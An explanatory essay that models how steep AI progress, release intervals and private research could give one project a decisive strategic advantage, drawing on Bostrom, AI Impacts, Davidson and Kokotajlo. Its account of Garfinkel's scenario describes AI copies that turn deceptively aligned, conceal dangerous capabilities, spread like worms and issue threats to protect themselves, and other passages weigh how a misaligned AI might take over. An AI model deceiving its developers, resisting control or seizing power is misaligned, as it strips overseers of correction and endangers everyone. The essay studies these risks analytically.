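# Whether releasing AI at intervals could turn steep progress into a decisive strategic advantage

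## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and how steep progress differs from a jump

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other sources of power large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). The actor might be a company, a government, or an AI system with goals of its own. People who worry about advanced AI have argued ever since over whether any project could gain such a lead. If one can, its aims or its AI's aims could determine everyone else's future. Otherwise, advanced AI will arrive in a world where several powers still hold each other in check.

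The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is very high and changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may take far more than the power to destroy, because the holder may also have to withstand every attack that others can launch, now or later. A state that could destroy its enemies but would be destroyed in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might give no advantage today.

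A decisive strategic advantage also has to belong to something that can act as a unit, so raw capability is not enough. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, notes that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still not dominate anyone, if they worked for many different owners. Most new technologies end up spread among many owners in this way.

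Bostrom also used "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to solve major global coordination problems. A holder of a decisive strategic advantage could create one by force. But Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a singleton is compatible with many people's wills shaping the future, so countries might also create one by agreement.

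### Why Bostrom tied the advantage to a fast transition

In Bostrom's account, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage when its capability gets far enough ahead of everyone else's. In some past technological races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how much progress happens in that time.

Bostrom classified takeoffs, the possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. Slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Suppose the second project is six months behind the leader. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the second project has AI nearly as good as the leader's throughout, and it has decades to catch up, steal the leader's work or find allies. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader reaches superintelligence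 months before the second project's takeoff begins.

The argument can hold even if a rival begins its own takeoff before the leader has finished. If takeoff accelerates, the rival may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. According to Katja Grace's summary, the gap also depends on other factors, including how readily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or seize its gains, and how easily a leader can keep its lead. Bostrom later argued that sharing code and methods openly would make the race closer, reducing the chance that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

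Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Katja Grace's reading group, thought a sufficiently large leap in productivity was conceivable but unlikely. He nonetheless agreed with Bostrom that if AI improved quickly enough, one project could become dominant, especially if most of the world had not expected it.

Very fast progress is different from a sudden jump, but the early discussion tended not to distinguish them. Katja Grace lists both as sources of a large gap, along with a project growing faster than its rivals for a long time, and treats the first two as much alike. They may well have similar effects on the size of the gap, but their likelihoods need to be judged separately, because evidence that technologies rarely jump is weak evidence about how fast they can progress without jumping.

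### How to measure a jump

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above the level its past trend would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind.)

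AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies the arithmetic. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been rising by two units a year. A new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

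AI Impacts' first example was computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. The group's later *Historic trends in chess AI* put the jump at four years, in 2008, and found none larger than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The jump is therefore too small to count as substantial on the group's own scale. It stands out on a graph mainly because the rest of the line is so regular.

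AI Impacts says that a discontinuity on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and more likely that everything depends on a single deployment. It adds that both outcomes arguably "require some large discontinuity." Since the group also thinks large discontinuities are rare and finds no convincing reason to expect one from AI, a reader could easily conclude that a decisive strategic advantage is improbable.

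The "arguably" matters because the same page later describes a possible exception, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before. But if the growth rate rose high enough soon enough, the result would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". If smooth growth can look like a jump to the people living through it, it might also leave a competitor behind as a jump would.

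### A break in the trend, a steep trend and a short wait

Take an invented index of AI capability that starts at 100 and doubles every year.

| End of year | Index | Gain during the year | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 17 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 33 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 67 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 133 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 267 |

In year 6 the index gains an average of 267 points a month, more than twice its gain in all of year 1. This is still not a jump, because anyone who had noticed the doubling could have predicted every row. The discontinuity is zero years throughout.

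That verdict depends on the researcher noticing the doubling. If the only records were from years 0, 1 and 6, and a researcher drew a straight line of 100 points a year through the first two, the last record would represent 62 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 57 years. An exponential curve through the same two points would show no discontinuity. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases and leaves the choice to the researcher's judgment. When growth speeds up, its researchers generally wait for two surprising records in a row before they treat the new pace as the trend. An accelerating curve can therefore be recorded as a series of jumps at first and as normal progress later.

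Steepness also depends on the units. A rival exactly one year behind trails by 100 points at the end of year 1 and by 3,200 at the end of year 6, yet on both dates the leader has exactly twice the rival's score. The rival has fallen much further behind if power depends on the difference in points, but not if it depends on the ratio, which would grow only if the doublings came faster. Which measure is right depends on what the points let their owner do, and no graph can show that.

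How much calendar time progress takes depends on both its slope and the distance left to cover. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI takes less than a year to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it, even if progress is continuous. This is partly because AI will probably be improving very quickly by then, and partly because AI that can do everything might not be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of everything. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of the model, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

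A break in the trend does not have to happen quickly. In the worked example, the 95-year discontinuity arose between two records five years apart, which may be ample time to see it coming.

The essay *Continuity Assumptions* argues that the difference between a jump in AI capabilities and very steep progress matters in practice, and that much of the disagreement about AI safety comes down to which of them people expect. In the comments, one reader asked how a jump would differ in practice from a smooth rise from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The essay's author replied that a developer with good monitoring could stop the rise partway, and that something able to learn that fast would probably have changed the world beforehand. Another reader gave what seems the better rule, that steep progress is equivalent to a jump once all of it happens within the time someone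 needs to notice and respond.

The result of that rule depends on who has to respond. A developer watching its own training run might respond within hours, while a competitor has to build a comparable system, which could take months. Progress slow enough for the developer to supervise may therefore still be too steep for the competitor to match.

The word "continuous" does little to clarify the difference between steep progress and a jump. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of "surprise". But *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* objects that many continuous curves are surprising. An S-shaped curve, for example, is smooth but hard to extrapolate from its early part. The essay argues that debates about continuity are really about how closely future progress in AI will resemble past progress.

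### How the argument moved away from jumps

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces how, in the years after *Superintelligence*, many arguments about AI risk stopped relying on a discontinuity, or sharp jump in capability. In that book, Bostrom argued that the danger came from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He assumed a sharp jump and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Much of his argument depended on the jump, because it explained how a single system could get so far ahead of all the others.

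Christiano and Grace still focused on the alignment problem, but they argued that misaligned AI could take the future out of the control of human values even if the transition were gradual rather than a jump. Other writers turned to dangers that do not depend on misalignment, such as deliberate misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski wanted to know which of these arguments had persuaded people to prioritize AI, which was not always clear.

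None of the newer arguments depends on a single winner, and many people stopped expecting one when they stopped expecting a jump in AI progress. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarizes the reasoning its author had often heard. (A soft takeoff is fast by historical standards, but continuous and spread over many projects.) On this reasoning, jumps are very rare, so people should expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth shared among many factions through trade and theft, and with rivals who are always "only slightly less powerful" than the leader. The weak point is "slightly", because the gap in power depends on how much the leader gains in the time it takes a rival to catch up to the leader's current position, and steep progress can bring large gains in a few months even when it is continuous.

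### When a capability exists and when people use it

A point on a progress curve usually marks the date when some system can first do something. Other people may not benefit until much later. A developer might finish a system in January, use it for its own research in February, offer it to selected users in May and sell it to the public in September. The last three steps are all deployments. Deployment inside the developer can speed up its research without outsiders knowing. Deployment to selected users might strengthen an army or a security firm while giving competitors little to study. Public deployment makes the capability available to everyone, including competitors.

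Gradual progress inside a company can therefore look like a jump to people outside it. To much of the public, a computer seemed to overtake the best human Go players within a few days in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The program had been improving inside DeepMind for months.

AI Impacts' measure would not detect a leap of this kind. Because it subtracts the time that has passed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of expected progress all at once counts as no discontinuity. Suppose a developer releases one system to the public at the end of year 4 and the next at the end of year 6, and on that day the best system available to users goes from 1,600 to 6,400 on the invented index. That is two doublings in two years, which matches the trend, so the discontinuity is zero. For most of those two years, though, the developer had a better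 system than anyone outside could use.

If progress stays smooth but is steep near human level, and the leading project releases its systems only at intervals, then whether a gap of that kind could become a decisive strategic advantage depends on how steep the progress is, how long developers hold systems back and how far behind their competitors are. It also depends on how large a lead anyone would need to dominate the world.

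## The argument that steep progress released at intervals gives a decisive lead

No published source appears to set out the full argument that steep progress, released at intervals, could give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. This section reconstructs it from separate pieces, most of them from writing on other topics.

### The premises

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

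1. Near human level, AI capability follows a smooth but steep curve, so a few months of progress make a large difference to what a system can do.
2. The leading project brings new systems into use only at intervals, and each one carries all the progress since the last.
3. The follower traces the same curve some months later, and for at least part of the time the best system it can use is older still.
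4. Some gap in capability is large enough to let the project that is ahead dominate everyone else.
5. The leader can act on that gap before the follower's next system comes into use.

If all five hold, the leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage even though progress never departs from its trend.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates steep progress without a jump in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The post covers a dispute between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a more abrupt transition. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, even though the rate of progress is the same.

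Most of the argument comes from adding a release schedule and a rival to this picture. A developer that released one system a year could move its users from a system at 66 to one at 200 in a day. A rival three months behind would then have a system at about 152 in its laboratory, and if its last release was six months old, its customers would be using one at about 88. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what a lead of 48 points over the rival's laboratory system, or 112 over its released one, would be worth in a real conflict. The release schedule adds only the difference between those two leads, so the argument depends on which lead counts.

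Older technologies show the same pattern at a slower pace. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* points out that rifles became slightly more accurate each decade. An army that bought new rifles every thirty years could have faced an enemy with much better ones, even though nobody had invented anything surprising.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thinks a developer would wait because government regulation makes it hard to deploy imperfect products and far from trivial to deploy finished ones. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* allows for such delays by distinguishing a "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", which depends much more on bottlenecks and deployment decisions. A developer might also wait out of caution, as in the scenario by Ben Garfinkel that closes this section.

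### The gap between two projects

Suppose the leader's capability rises by *s* points a month, and the follower makes the same progress *L* months later. After *t* months, the leader's best system is at *st* points and the follower's is at *s*(*t* − *L*). The gap is always *sL*, whatever either project releases.

Now suppose that each project releases its best system to the public every *T* months. Between releases the public product stands still while the work behind it moves on. Let *w* be the number of months between a release by the leader and the follower's next one. On the day the leader releases, the follower's product is already *T* − *w* months old, and it came from a project that was *L* months behind to begin with. The gap between the two products is therefore

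*s*(*L* + *T* − *w*), for *w* months.

Then the follower releases. Its product is now *w* months fresher than the leader's, but it still comes from a project that is *L* months behind, so the gap changes to

*s*(*L* − *w*), for the remaining *T* − *w* months.

The average gap between the products, weighted by how long each gap lasts, is exactly *sL*, the same as the gap between the two private systems. Because *w* can be anything from zero to *T*, the gap between products can range from *s*(*L* − *T*) to *s*(*L* + *T*). The lower figure is negative when the interval is longer than the lag, so the follower's product is sometimes better.

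For a lag of three months and an interval of six, the gaps look like this in months of progress:

| Follower releases this long after the leader | Leader's lead until then | Leader's lead for the rest of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months of progress, for 1 month | 2 months of progress, for 5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months of progress, for 3 months | none, for 3 months |
| 5 months | 4 months of progress, for 5 months | −2 months of progress, for 1 month |

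The lead averages three months in every row. Its peak can approach nine months of progress, three times the true lag, but only if the follower releases almost immediately afterwards, which ends the peak. A leader can have a very large peak or a long one, but not both, and on equal schedules either is offset by a smaller lead later in the cycle.

If two months of progress were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and only public products counted, the last row would imply, oddly, that the leader and the follower take turns having one.

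### Whom the wait leaves behind

The public, and any government without its own AI project, can use only what developers sell. The leader's private system improves on its last release by *s* points a month, so these users can be *sT* points behind just before the next release, and on average they are half that far behind. A competitor's release can shorten the wait. In the last row of the table, the follower releases a better product than the leader's a month before the leader's next release.

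A follower with its own laboratory is in a much better position. With a lag of three months and an interval of six, the follower's private system overtakes the leader's latest public release three months after that release, and stays ahead of it until the next one. The follower can estimate from its own work what the leader has, so the next release should not come as much of a surprise. If the follower uses its private system to defend itself, it is only *sL* points behind the leader.

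Against such a rival, intervals matter only if it cannot use its own unreleased systems. This could happen if a training run took months and produced nothing usable until the end, or if a law or the rival's own safety rules forbade any use before testing was complete. It could also happen if the people who have to respond were outside the project. For example, an army that buys AI from the rival may have access only to finished products, even while the rival's researchers work with something much better.

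The leader's position is strongest when this restriction applies only to the follower. Suppose the leader uses each improvement internally at once, while the follower can use a system only after releasing it. The gap starts at *sL* after each of the follower's releases and grows to *s*(*L* + *T*) just before the next. Its average is *s*(*L* + *T*/2), which is six months of progress in the example instead of three. This lead lasts and comes entirely from the follower's delay.

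The general rule, for a leader that waits *T*₁ months between usable systems and a follower that waits *T*₂, is an average gap of

*s*(*L* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁)/2).

A leader therefore shrinks its lead if it withholds systems even from its own staff. If it withholds them only from outsiders, it keeps its full lead over its rival and also gains one over the public. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) proposed that secrecy could also help a leader because hoarding research lengthens the lag, which is fixed in the simple model here.

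A related argument is that software is cheap to copy, so an enormous number of AGIs could exist soon after the first. AI Impacts replies that all software is cheap to copy and that this rarely causes a jump, because the public is usually already using a slightly worse program. A new audio player can spread to every computer and change very little, since each copy replaces a player that was nearly as good.

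That reply works when the program in wide use is recent or progress is slow. If the last public release is six months old and progress is steep, the new system is much better than the one it replaces, and because copying is cheap, the whole improvement spreads at once. AI Impacts accepts that human-level software, if it appeared immediately, might spread fast because it would be so much better than what computers were running. The group adds that such software would already be a discontinuity by other measures. With a long enough interval between releases, customers could face a similar jump even if progress had stayed exactly on trend, though a rival laboratory would not be in the customers' position.

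### When research output doubles every few months

Each improvement in AI that does AI research could help produce the next, so its progress may not be a fixed number of points a month. Suppose instead that the amount of research a project's AI can do in a month doubles every *d* months. A lead of *m* months of progress then multiplies the leader's research output, relative to the other side's, by 2^(*m*/*d*).

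The table uses the same three-month lag and six-month interval, and shows how many times more research the leader's newest system can do than each of three older systems.

| Doubling time | Follower's newest private system (3 months behind) | Leader's own last release, just before the next (6 months behind) | Follower's last release, at the highest peak (9 months behind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
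| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |

When output doubles once a year, none of the leads in the table looks decisive. A project with 1.7 times its rival's research output has a good commercial lead but little more. When output doubles every month, even the follower's private system is eight times weaker than the leader's, and the release interval can multiply that gap by up to another 64. The schedule is the same in both cases, so whether intervals have a harmless or an enormous effect depends almost entirely on how steep progress is.

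Doubling times as short as one to three months would need a large acceleration, which Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023) suggests might be possible. Davidson guessed that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and that software progress might become about ten times faster once AI could do all of the research. If output had been doubling once a year, a tenfold speedup in software progress alone would cut the doubling time to a little over two months, and a tenfold speedup in all progress would cut it to a little over one month. Davidson also warned that bottlenecks might prevent the acceleration.

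The ratio of 512 is a limit that no leader could use, because the follower's next release would end it at once. If the follower releases a month after the leader, the ratio is 256 for that month. If the follower releases after three months, the ratio is 64 for three months and then falls to one, because the follower's new product matches the leader's. Throughout, the two projects' private systems stay a factor of eight apart.

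### A curve that keeps accelerating

If research output has a constant doubling time, a three-month lag always leaves the same ratio between the leader's output and the follower's. The ratio grows if the doublings speed up. In a simple example, output is inversely proportional to the number of months left before some date. Output then doubles whenever the months left halve, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

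When the leader is τ months from the date, the follower is where the leader was *L* months earlier, at τ + *L* months from it. The ratio of their outputs is

(τ + *L*) ÷ τ = 1 + *L*/τ.

With a constant lag of three months, the leader has 1.25 times the follower's output a year before the date, twice as much three months before, four times as much one month before, and 13 times as much a quarter of a month (about a week) before. These ratios compare private systems, so release intervals don't affect them. If a rival were limited to a product nine months behind the leader, the leader would have 10 times the rival's output one month before the date and 37 times as much a quarter of a month before.

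No real process could follow this curve to the end, because output would become infinite, so the leader's advantage depends on where the curve levels off. If the leader's progress stops a week before the date when the curve would reach infinity, its 13-fold advantage starts to shrink at once as the follower moves up the same curve. The ratio falls to 9 after a month, 5 after two months and 1 after three. Over the whole episode, the leader has at least ten times the follower's output for about 25 days, and at least five times for about two and a half months.

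When progress accelerates, an ordinary lag between projects can therefore give the leader a very large advantage, which is close to Bostrom's original argument. But the advantage is temporary unless the leader can keep progress going or stop the follower.

### What the leader would need

A peak is useful only if it lasts long enough for the leader to do something with it. Let *D* be the smallest gap that would be decisive, and *A* the number of months the leader needs to turn the gap into control. The follower must not release for at least *A* months after the leader does, and this takes *A* months of progress off the highest possible peak. For two projects on equal schedules that can use only their released systems, the condition is

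*s*(*L* + *T* − *A*) ≥ *D*, where *A* is no longer than *T*.

A campaign that takes years cannot rely on a peak lead that lasts only a few months. If acting takes a whole interval, *A* equals *T* and the condition becomes *sL* ≥ *D*, so the interval adds nothing and the lag alone has to be decisive.

The result therefore needs all of these to be true:

- The slope is steep enough for a few months of progress to matter a great deal.
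- The interval is long, and the follower cannot use newer systems of its own while it lasts.
- The lag does not shrink to nothing, for instance because the follower copies the leader's work.
- There is a gap that would be decisive, and the peak exceeds it.
- The leader recognises its chance and completes whatever it has to do before the follower's next system comes into use.

The terms can make up for each other to some extent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times a rival's research output would be decisive. With a three-month lag and no intervals, output would have to double about every 27 days. With a six-month interval and one month needed to act, it would have to double slightly faster than every two and a half months. If acting took three months, the doubling time would have to be under two months. The interval therefore lowers the required rate of progress by a factor of between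 two and three, which would help the argument considerably if progress were fast but not extreme.

The size of a decisive gap is much harder to estimate. Chess gives some idea of how differences in ability turn into victories. Under Elo, its standard rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. If AI gained 50 points a year at some contest, a nine-month lead would raise its expected score against a rival AI only from 50% to 55%. At 50 points a month, the same lead would give 93%, and the three-month lag alone would give 70%. But a real struggle for power has no agreed rules, and the sides start with different armies, factories and allies, so even an AI that would win nine games in ten might not dominate its rivals.

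A smooth rise in capability could also cross a threshold where its usefulness changes suddenly. For example, boats might improve steadily until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts discusses this case and replies that people work hardest on improvements with large rewards. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build a gun that passed that speed. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price, with no great leap in value for money. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they were a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

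This reply is good for markets but weaker for domination, because a state that paid a hundred times the usual price for the only fast guns would still be the only one that had them. The reply does apply to rivals, however. A visible threshold with a huge reward behind it should draw money and talent to the follower as well, which would tend to shorten the lag just when the leader most needs it.

The threshold might also lie well below general human ability. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, quotes the nanotechnology and AI researcher Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before some lesser AI that could be decisive in the hands of a clever and well-resourced group. If he is right, the rate of progress that matters is the rate when this lesser AI arrives, which may be slower than the rate after AI takes over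 its own research.

The same page offers a guess about why Christiano would expect no single winner even once a fast takeoff is possible. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back fairly effectively. They would also soon reach the leader's present level, though the leader would have moved on by then. In the model, "soon" means *L* months. Issawiki suggests that Christiano would agree there would be a single winner if someone dropped a self-improving AI into a world with no comparable systems. The two cases differ in what the other side can use to defend itself during those months. A follower with a quarter of the leader's capability might hold out until its own next system is ready, while a government relying on year-old commercial software might not.

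A leader could also try to make a brief peak permanent by using it to buy factories and computing hardware, or to win customers who will not switch back. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Tobias Sytsma for the American research organisation RAND, models how temporary first-mover leads in AGI could turn into economic dominance. If this works, the leader needs only to end each cycle with more resources than it started with, and does not have to gain a decisive advantage before the follower's next release. The simple model leaves this out because it gives both projects the same slope for ever, which probably makes the argument look weaker than it is. However, the model also leaves out whatever the follower learns by studying the leader's releases, and that omission makes the argument look stronger.

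### Garfinkel's scenario of companies that hold back

The clearest published description of delayed deployment causing a large leap is a "toy scenario" set in 2035, in Ben Garfinkel's slides *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*. The slides are for a talk about AI escaping human control, which Garfinkel gave at an effective altruism conference in London on 20 May 2023. Garfinkel worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

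In the scenario, a company called AICorp is beta-testing AgentAI, a system that can carry out long-term plans and far exceeds human skill at many tasks. It is much more advanced than anything companies have deployed, partly because caution has led them to "hold back". AICorp believes it has removed the system's dangerous capabilities, but the system still has them and is not using them. They might include persuasion, extortion, weapon design, finding weaknesses in software, and AI research.

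AICorp runs vast numbers of copies with full access to the internet and cannot watch all of them closely. The copies keep learning and grow different from one another. Some are or become deceptively aligned, meaning they only appear to share their developer's goals, and these begin to use the dangerous capabilities. By the time people understand the extent of the problem, much of the damage is done. The systems can spread between computers like worms or make threats to protect themselves, and the scenario ends in disaster.

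Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk, *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, describes the new system as a significant advance on earlier deployed ones but doesn't explain the leap. Garfinkel looked over the write-up and judged it essentially accurate. The explanation that companies had been holding back appears only in Garfinkel's slides, as half a sentence, and Garfinkel gives no figure for how long they waited or how fast capability was rising.

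The scenario supports the premise about intervals but provides almost no evidence about rivals. The leap it describes is between AgentAI and the systems already in use, which is the gap *sT* in the model. Several companies have been holding back, so AICorp's competitors may have systems of similar strength in their own laboratories. AICorp does not dominate anyone either. It does not know what its system can do, and it cannot plan a takeover with abilities it believes it has deleted. Only the copies of AgentAI could hold a decisive strategic advantage, but they would have to act together, and in Garfinkel's scenario they diverge.

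In this scenario, the long wait leaves everyone else unprepared. Garfinkel hopes that AI will eventually help people monitor other AI systems and defend against them. People outside the laboratories would have to build those defences with the older AI that companies had already deployed, and test them against that same AI. A misaligned system released after a long interval would therefore face defences designed for something much weaker, even if five companies had equally good systems in reserve.

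Garfinkel nonetheless counts voluntary moratoriums among the imperfect measures that might reduce the danger, even though caution helped to cause the disaster. Both could be right, because in the model the effect of a pause depends on what companies stop doing. The leap grows by *s* points for every month that they hold back deployment but keep improving their systems. If they also stop improving them, *s* is zero during the pause, so the leap doesn't grow and people outside the companies have more time to prepare for it.

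## The argument that a leader gains by keeping research private

The gap between two projects' private systems depends on the lag between them, which the model in the previous section fixed at three months. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could pull further ahead just by keeping its discoveries private. The argument does not depend on a jump or a release schedule. It starts from a forecast, which Kokotajlo attributed to Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to dominate the world.

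The estimate covers only the ability to conquer the world, and Kokotajlo did not expect a group of people to do so. He worried that a misaligned AI in the leading project might, and he thought a project with a well-aligned AI might use its power for something milder, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

### Countries rated like chess players

Kokotajlo applied chess's Elo ratings to war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, which in chess would mean winning about nine games in ten. In 1941 the Axis powers were perhaps 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, so they were likely but not certain to lose.

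Ratings can also compare strength across different dates. Kokotajlo thought that if the whole of Germany in 1939 had travelled back to 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of that time. More generally, he claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier.

His evidence was mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. In a dogfight, planes could shoot down aircraft thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly beat large empires, and any great power of 1910 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

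The ratings are guesses, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. The naval examples are good evidence that a thirty-year lead wins battles, but weaker evidence that it lets a country conquer the world, because a fleet that can sink every other ship still needs coal, shells and soldiers to occupy what it has beaten. Colonial conquests are closer to world conquest, since the conquerors did hold the territory, though it often took them decades and the help of local allies. The thought experiment also moves an entire country through time, with its factories and army, whereas a single company thirty years ahead of its surroundings would be in a much weaker position.

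### From thirty years to a few months

Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress were ten times as fast, and 0.3 years, or just under four months, if it were a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage during a soft takeoff, and thought leads of about a year were normal for technology projects.

In the future Kokotajlo sketched, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, backed by huge investments or government money. They keep using public research but stop adding to it. The leader starts a year ahead of the second project, but spying, sales and leaks cut that lead to six months. By then, Kokotajlo wrote, six months bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years at the industrial-era pace, and it is "at least reasonably likely" that the leader could take over the world.

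At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would bring as much progress as 5 to 50 years did before, so the higher figures are either a mistake or rest on an unstated assumption that progress has become even faster. By Kokotajlo's thirty-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

The proportional scaling is a conjecture. Kokotajlo supported it by arguing that a thirty-year lead was probably not enough for world conquest through most of human history but probably has been since the Industrial Revolution. That suggests the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, but not that it shrinks in exact proportion. He later called his model "a bit janky" and said he would like to see data on whether the necessary lead and the pace of progress had moved together.

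### How a project can lead without out-inventing the world

People often told Kokotajlo that one project could overpower the rest of the world only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish them or keep them private. Each project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries knows the most, however small its share of all discoveries.

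Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, three rivals make 10 each, and none of the four publishes any. Everyone else together makes 100 and publishes them all.

| | Discoveries per year | Known after 1 year | Known after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12, all private | 112 | 560 |
| Each of three rivals | 10, all private | 110 | 550 |
| Everyone else together | 100, all public | 100 | 500 |

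The leader makes only about 8% of the world's discoveries, but it knows more than any other project, and its lead grows by two discoveries a year. If the rivals and the public pooled everything they knew, they would have 650 discoveries after five years, more than the leader, but none of them has access to that pool.

With these numbers, the leader gains only a tiny lead. A rival makes 110 discoveries a year, so it would close a gap of 10 in 33 days, and the leader would need 55 years to get a full year ahead. Kokotajlo expected the real gap to grow much faster, because a project that knows more should also discover more. The toy model leaves out this feedback, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

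### Leaks, money and coalitions

A leader benefits from private discoveries only while they stay private. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common during a soft takeoff, because the people and institutions keeping the secrets would still be human. If secrets usually last three years and research becomes ten times faster, a leader could keep private what would previously have been thirty years of progress. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still took four more years to make its own.

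Those four years also depended on how fast the Soviet Union could do the rest of the work. A rival whose AI made that work ten times faster might need only five months. Kokotajlo's example supports the claim that secrets do not instantly close a gap, but gives no reason to think the gap would still last for years.

A project that hides its inventions may also struggle to earn money from them. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already went years without a profit, and that DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a secretive leader for about five years.

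The idea that a backer could fund a leader who keeps its research private is more plausible in today's economy than in one transformed by AI. If rivals were selling their AI in an enormous boom and reinvesting the profits, a backer rich enough to fund the leader in the first year might be relatively poor by the third. However, the leader could sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, or rely on funding from a government that taxed the boom.

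Kokotajlo noted that Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officials. He thought a single AI project could keep secrets much better than a whole economy.

Coalitions are a more serious problem for the argument. In the table above, 500 of the leader's 560 discoveries came from other people. If everyone else shared their work and shut the leader out, they would gain 130 discoveries a year and the leader would gain 12.

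Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few brilliant people talking face to face. But that reason weakens once AI does most of the research. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. This preserves the conclusion's wording more than its substance, because a coalition of most of the world's governments and companies would be very different from one company dominating them all, even if, as Kokotajlo suspected, only a few people controlled it.

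### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months after writing the essay, Kokotajlo realised that a key step was wrong, and he explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

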